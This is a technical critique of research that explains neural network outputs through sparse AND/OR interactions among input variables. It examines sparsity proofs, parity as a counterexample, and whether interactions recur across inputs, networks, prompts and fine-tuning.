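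The new bound on the number of salient interactions is M/(ηε). M is now the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of the AND and OR totals for each order, given that these totals must reproduce the average outputs to within a tolerance ε. Previously, M was the highest order. The same ε is the threshold for a salient effect, and the ratio η now covers all orders together.

This version handles the ripple by including the tolerance in the mathematics instead of applying it in a cleaning step beforehand. With ε = 0.02, the straight line is an acceptable match for the invented function, so M is at most 1, whereas the absolute order totals of the exact effects add up to 420.

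The group studied M by simulation and did not derive a general limit on it from the two criteria. For each combination of n, C and ε, it generated 10,000 random sequences of average outputs that satisfy both criteria, and computed M for each sequence. The 95th percentile of M was at most 7.8 for one set of combinations and at most 108.5 for another. These percentiles describe the simulated sequences, not a sample of networks.

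M also has to be divided by η and ε to give a number of interactions, although the group compares it directly with the number of candidates. With an ε of 0.02 and the average η for language models, 0.376, each unit of M permits about 133 salient interactions. An M of 7.8 would permit more than 1,000, about half of the 2,048 candidates for ten variables. The division matters less for larger n, because the number of candidates doubles with every added variable.

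M is also a problematic limit because it is the smallest sum of order totals that the averages allow. The interactions an experimenter extracts may have larger totals, in which case M/(ηε) is too low to be a strict upper bound on their number.

To check the criteria on image networks, the group merged neighbouring blocks of the early layer into 13 variables covering the whole grid and ran the networks on all 8,192 masked versions. It reports that both criteria hold for most inputs across its image, language and 3D-shape networks. The ratio η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of language-model samples and 86.9% of image-network samples, and it averaged 0.247 across the image-network samples.

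### Cancellation is where the sparsity enters

Both versions of the proof require that η not be very small. Neither derives this from the other conditions, and neither could, because averages over all selections of a given size give no information about how much interactions of the same order cancel out.

Suppose a network's output rises by 0.1 with each of ten variables. It has ten interactions, all of order one. Now suppose half the sets of each higher order gain an effect of +0.1 and the other half gain −0.1, leaving out one set where the number is odd. Each order's additions total zero, so all the average outputs stay the same. Monotonicity, p, smoothness and the 2026 value of M don't change either. But the network now has 1,020 salient interactions instead of ten.

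Only η reflects the difference. Under the 2026 definition, it falls from 1 to about 0.01 because the total absolute effect rises from 1 to 102 while the signed order totals still add up to 1. Interactions can be sparse only if the total absolute effect is small, so requiring a reasonably large η assumes a good part of the conclusion.

Measuring η instead of assuming it doesn't make the argument much stronger. To calculate η for an input, the experimenter needs the effect of every set, and could then count the salient ones without the bound. The bound would be more useful for inputs with too many variables to test exhaustively, but η is unknown for those inputs.

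The cutoff of 0.1 is also only slightly above what random effects would give. If the 1,023 non-empty AND effects of a ten-variable input were drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero, η would be about 0.09. The measured averages of 0.376 and 0.247 are well above this. But effects tend to cancel less when there are few of them, and η is exactly 1 when each order has a single effect, so the high averages may be a result of sparsity as much as a reason for it.

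The proofs establish that if a network's average output changes gently as variables are masked, to within a small tolerance, the signed totals of its interactions can be small. Whether the individual interactions are also few depends on how much they cancel, which has so far been an experimental question.

### Functions with dense interactions

Ren and colleagues list several cases in which interactions are not sparse. Two of them also came up in the counts: random noise in the outputs, and OR relations among many variables described only with ANDs. A third is a periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs. The clearest case is parity, whether a number is odd or even.

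Let the output be 1 if an odd number of variables is present and 0 otherwise. Each variable alone has an effect of 1. A pair has the output 0, so its effect is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. With three variables the output is 1, the three pairs contribute 0, the three single variables contribute +3, and the effect is 4. For every non-empty set:

I(S) = (−2)^(|S|−1)

With ten variables, all 1,023 non-empty sets have an effect, and the largest in magnitude is −512, although the output is always 0 or 1. The usual threshold is 5% of the largest magnitude, or 25.6, which hides many of these effects. Only the 386 sets of six or more variables exceed it and count as salient interactions.

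Parity violates the assumptions because its average output jumps between 0 and 1 instead of rising. Ren and colleagues also trained a small network on a related task, judging whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. The network reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training strings, and p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, compared with at most about 1.5 for the language models. A network can therefore learn a function that falls well outside the comfortable range for p. Ren and colleagues don't report how many salient interactions this network had.

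They regard parity as untypical of classification because it contains "no inference patterns". That is true only if an inference pattern must be an AND of a few variables. Parity is a simple rule that needs just one term and a constant in the Fourier representation.

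## Whether the same interactions recur across inputs and networks

A short list of interactions describes how a network responds to masked versions of one input. To count as a concept, an interaction should also appear beyond that input. If a face classifier has learned something about the two eyes together, the set {left eye, right eye} should be salient in many faces, and probably in other networks trained for the same task. Because the formula for I(S) does not guarantee this, Li and Zhang considered recurrence more important than sparsity when judging whether interactions are concepts.

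### Comparing one input with another

Interactions can be compared across inputs only if the inputs have variables that correspond. The top-left patch of one photograph may show hair, while the same patch of another shows a wall. Li and Zhang used tables of data, in which every row has the same columns, and images and 3D shapes in which they had labelled the same parts by hand. Each of 50 faces, for example, had a forehead, two eyes, a nose, two cheeks, a mouth, a chin and hair. By labelling these parts, they had already decided which units might be meaningful. They also found sparse interactions between patches segmented by an algorithm, including one that covered both eyes, but their only evidence that these interactions recurred was example pictures.

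To measure recurrence, the researchers listed the salient interactions of every input in a category and put the most frequent ones in a "dictionary". A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions contained, on average, about 60% to 80% of an input's salient interactions. This test set the threshold for salience at 10% of the largest effect, rather than the usual 5%. At 5%, the same coverage required 40 to 150 interactions.

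Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with both AND and OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a network that detects eyeglasses in CelebA face photographs, and 68.7% in PointNet on 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet. They report no comparison of this kind between prompts for language models, where the words in one sentence have no fixed counterparts in another.

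Nine variables give 1,024 candidate effects, so a random dictionary of 100 of them would cover about 10%. The fair baseline is higher because the researchers tested each dictionary on the inputs they built it from. If each of 50 faces had 30 salient interactions scattered at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about a quarter of each face's list, which is still far below the measured figures.

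However, simplicity could explain part of the difference. Nine parts form only 36 pairs, so a dictionary of 100 can hold each individual part and both the AND and the OR of every pair. A network that responded a little to every part and every pair would score well without learning any particular combination. Neither paper reports how well a dictionary built from one category covers another, which would be a more informative test.

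Li and Zhang also checked whether a recurring interaction pushes the output in the same direction each time. For each set, they counted the inputs where its effect was salient and positive and the inputs where it was salient and negative, then divided the larger count by the total. The average of this ratio, weighted towards frequent sets, usually exceeded 0.8. In PointNet, for instance, {light, front wheel, mid frame} raised the score for "motorbike" in all five examples they show.

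The lowest possible score is 0.5, but random signs would average more than that. A set salient on only one input always scores 1. With random signs, a set salient on two inputs would average 0.75, and a set salient on 50 would average about 0.56, so a score of 0.8 is good evidence only for sets that are salient on many inputs. Li and Zhang call this measure "discrimination power", but all the inputs come from one category, so it can't measure whether an interaction separates motorbikes from anything else.

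### Three ways to make a network fail the test

Li and Zhang also trained networks that they expected to learn no transferable concepts. In two experiments, they used a dataset for locating a device indoors from Wi-Fi signal strength. In one, they gave a growing share of the training examples random labels, which the network could only memorise. In the other, they mixed growing amounts of random noise into the inputs. In both, dictionaries of a given size covered less and signs became less consistent.

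Universal matching holds exactly for these networks, as it does for any other, so the decline shows that the formula does not guarantee recurrence. This is probably the most convincing result in the ICML paper. It is less clear that the decline has to do with concepts in particular, since almost any description of a network's behaviour would become less regular if the network had to memorise random labels.

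In the third experiment, Li and Zhang trained networks to tell birds from patches of background, and gave them an easy shortcut by colouring every bird blue and every background red. The networks reached 100% accuracy, but sets of three or more variables contributed a smaller share of the salient effects than in networks trained on the original pictures. Li and Zhang conclude that the networks had become simple models that ignored how the parts of a bird combine.

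They did not measure recurrence in this case, but it would probably have been high, because recurrence measures regularity and a shortcut is regular. In a network that only detects blue, every blue patch should raise the score in every picture.

### Comparing one network with another

For two networks and the same input, Li and Zhang measured the share of the first network's salient interactions that were also salient in the second. The second network's threshold stayed at 5% of its largest effect, while they raised the first's from 5% to 30%. Across their tests, the overlap rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. The following figures are for pairs of image networks that recognise a handwritten 3, all with 100% accuracy:

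| Threshold for the first network | Two VGG-13 networks | Two VGG-16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Nearly all of one network's strongest interactions appear on the other network's longer list. When both lists use the same threshold, about four in ten are missing from the other's list, even though the two networks have the same architecture and solve the same easy task.

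As a control, Li and Zhang drew random lists of the same lengths, which usually overlapped by less than 0.05. This control is weak because a set of six variables is as likely to be drawn as a single variable. Suppose each network has 30 salient interactions among nine variables. Two random lists drawn from all 512 possible sets would overlap by about 6%. If all the salient interactions were single variables or pairs, random lists drawn from those 45 sets would overlap by about 67%. Real lists also contain larger sets, so the right baseline is somewhere in between. Drawing random sets of the same sizes as the real ones would give a much better estimate.

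A more basic difficulty is that two networks with similar outputs on masked samples must also have similar low-order interactions. If their outputs differ by at most 0.1 on every masked sample, their effects differ by at most 0.2 for a single variable, 0.4 for a pair, and 6.4 for six variables. A large low-order effect in one network will therefore also appear in the other.

The overlap is still informative, because two networks that agree on complete images could disagree on fragments. It is evidence that the networks behave similarly, but it doesn't show that they compute their outputs in the same way.

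### Extracting interactions from two networks together

When both AND and OR interactions are extracted, two runs of the extraction can find different interactions in the same network. Chen and colleagues found an overlap of 21% between two such runs, the highest of four results. The others, for AND and OR interactions in two sizes of BERT, were between 11% and 18%. A low overlap between two networks could therefore come entirely from the extraction.

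They solve this by extracting interactions from both networks at once. Suppose that two descriptions fit each network equally well, one with an effect of 1 for {black, dog} and the other with an effect of 1 for {black, over}. Separate extractions might produce a different description for each network. The joint method minimises a sum in which each set of words contributes only the larger of the two networks' absolute effects. The sum is 2 if the descriptions differ and 1 if they match, so minimising it gives both networks the same description.

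A second term adds a fraction of all the effects in both networks, so that the optimiser doesn't fill the lists with redundant interactions. The method also starts from a common division of the outputs into AND and OR parts and limits how far each network can depart from it.

Joint extraction favours overlap by design. For one example sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions under joint extraction and 16 under separate extraction. The networks and the sentence were the same, so the method produced the additional nine. If many descriptions fit equally well, it is reasonable to choose the ones that make the networks most alike, but the resulting overlap is closer to the maximum the outputs allow than to a neutral estimate.

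The method cannot make arbitrary networks look alike, because each network's effects must still reproduce its own outputs. Applying the method to networks trained for unrelated tasks could show how much agreement it can create. Chen and colleagues found that networks shared fewer exact AND effects, which the optimiser cannot adjust.

### Simple interactions are shared more often

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient and had the same sign in both models. The proportion shared was largest for single words and pairs, and there were too few interactions among eight to ten words to draw conclusions. For each prompt, the researchers explained a next word that both models ranked first, so the results apply only to predictions on which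 the models agreed.

They also tested whether interactions generalize to new data. They divided the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 categories, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. An interaction in the first network counted as generalizable if the second network had it too. More than 70% of the total effect was generalizable at order one, compared with 32.75% at order six.

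Across interactions of all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect were generalizable. Most of the effect the method extracted was therefore specific to one of two networks with the same architecture and task. The networks had trained for 256 rounds, long enough to overfit, which may have lowered these percentages.

The decline with order fits the group's view that simple patterns are more reliable. But the formula would produce some decline anyway, because it amplifies small differences between two networks' outputs just as it amplifies noise.

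### Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model

If interactions are concepts that a language model relies on, they should persist when the prompt changes slightly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tested this on 50 open models by changing only details of the template around each multiple-choice question and its options, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". The paper comes from Tongji University, though its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the ICLR paper on sparsity.

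When changing the template altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, as would be expected if the signs under the two templates were unrelated. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, though low-order interactions were the most stable.

The paper also scores how much each model's effects change, from 0 for no change to 2 for any reversal of sign. An effect that quadruples scores 1.2. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 1.268.

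Some of this instability may come from the extraction, since two runs on the same BERT model agreed so little. Even so, the instability is hard to reconcile with the idea that a salient interaction is a stable piece of knowledge. The questions were the same word for word, so the change was much smaller than from one face to another.

Studies of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, show a similar pattern. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Early in fine-tuning, the models lost many interactions, mostly high-order ones, and almost none of these were present in a second model with a different architecture. A small, mostly low-order group persisted and settled within about 1,000 training steps. In most cases, the second model shared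 more than half of this group, measured by strength.

The researchers call the lost interactions noise, which may be right, but those interactions had passed the test of salience. Chen and colleagues had already written that interactions found in only one network do not appear to be "faithful concepts", even if they satisfy sparsity and universal matching. This stricter definition of a concept changes the claim. If interactions that fail to recur are defined as noise, then concepts recur by definition, and the question becomes how much of a network's output the recurring interactions explain. In the Tiny-ImageNet test, they made up less than half of the total effect.

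### Does recurrence follow from sparsity?

Ren and colleagues argue that transferability follows from sparsity and universal matching, so it needs no separate evidence. If interactions did not transfer, they reason, the network would use different salient interactions for each input and encode an "explosively large" total number of patterns.

It would be surprising if no interactions recurred across inputs, but this would not contradict sparsity or matching. Both properties apply to one input at a time, and neither limits the number of different interactions over all inputs. With ten variables, 34 inputs could each have 30 salient AND interactions without sharing any. With 30 variables, there are enough sets for more than 35 million such inputs. A lookup table that assigned each input its own 30 interactions would satisfy both properties perfectly without any transfer.

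The argument still needs a limit on how many patterns a network can store. Such a limit is plausible because a network has finitely many weights, but Ren and colleagues don't derive one. Counting also weakens their case when there are few variables, because some sets of variables must then recur whether or not they mean anything. With ten variables and 30 interactions per input, this happens once there are more than 34 inputs.

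### From concepts to projections

The group has never claimed to have a psychological definition of a concept. Ren and colleagues set "cognitive issues" aside and ask only whether a small set of patterns can account for a network's outputs. Chen and colleagues write that nobody can define a human concept mathematically.

An interaction can be far from what people usually mean by a concept. Li and Zhang explained why OPT-1.3B predicts "glucoses" after a sentence about diabetes and how the body uses and stores something. "Diabetes" alone had an effect of 3.10 and {body, stores} had 3.08, both of which make sense. But {Diabetes, body, stores} had an effect of −2.01, and no obvious concept makes "glucoses" less likely when all three words are present. A simpler explanation is that either clue is nearly enough for the prediction, so a description that adds up ANDs counts some evidence twice and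 needs the negative effect to correct for it.

The August 2026 restatement allows this reading. Zhang and colleagues now describe interactions as an "analytical lens" and say that their method "projects" the patterns a network really uses onto the space of AND and OR interactions. They write that interactions in language models can be roughly understood as phrases the model has learned, although these may differ from human intuition. The projection account fits their concession that other descriptions are possible. It is also much easier to defend than the claim that networks encode symbolic concepts, because a projection can be accurate and useful even if nothing inside the network corresponds to its individual terms.

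The same paper nevertheless suggests that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they, unlike individual neurons, transfer between inputs and models. It gives no measurements of neurons to support this, and Chen and colleagues themselves cite 2023 work by Dravid and colleagues that identified units expressing similar concepts in different image networks.

Interactions are also easier to match across networks than neurons are. A motorbike's front wheel is the same input variable for every network because the experimenter labelled it, but researchers have to search for a neuron's counterpart in another network.
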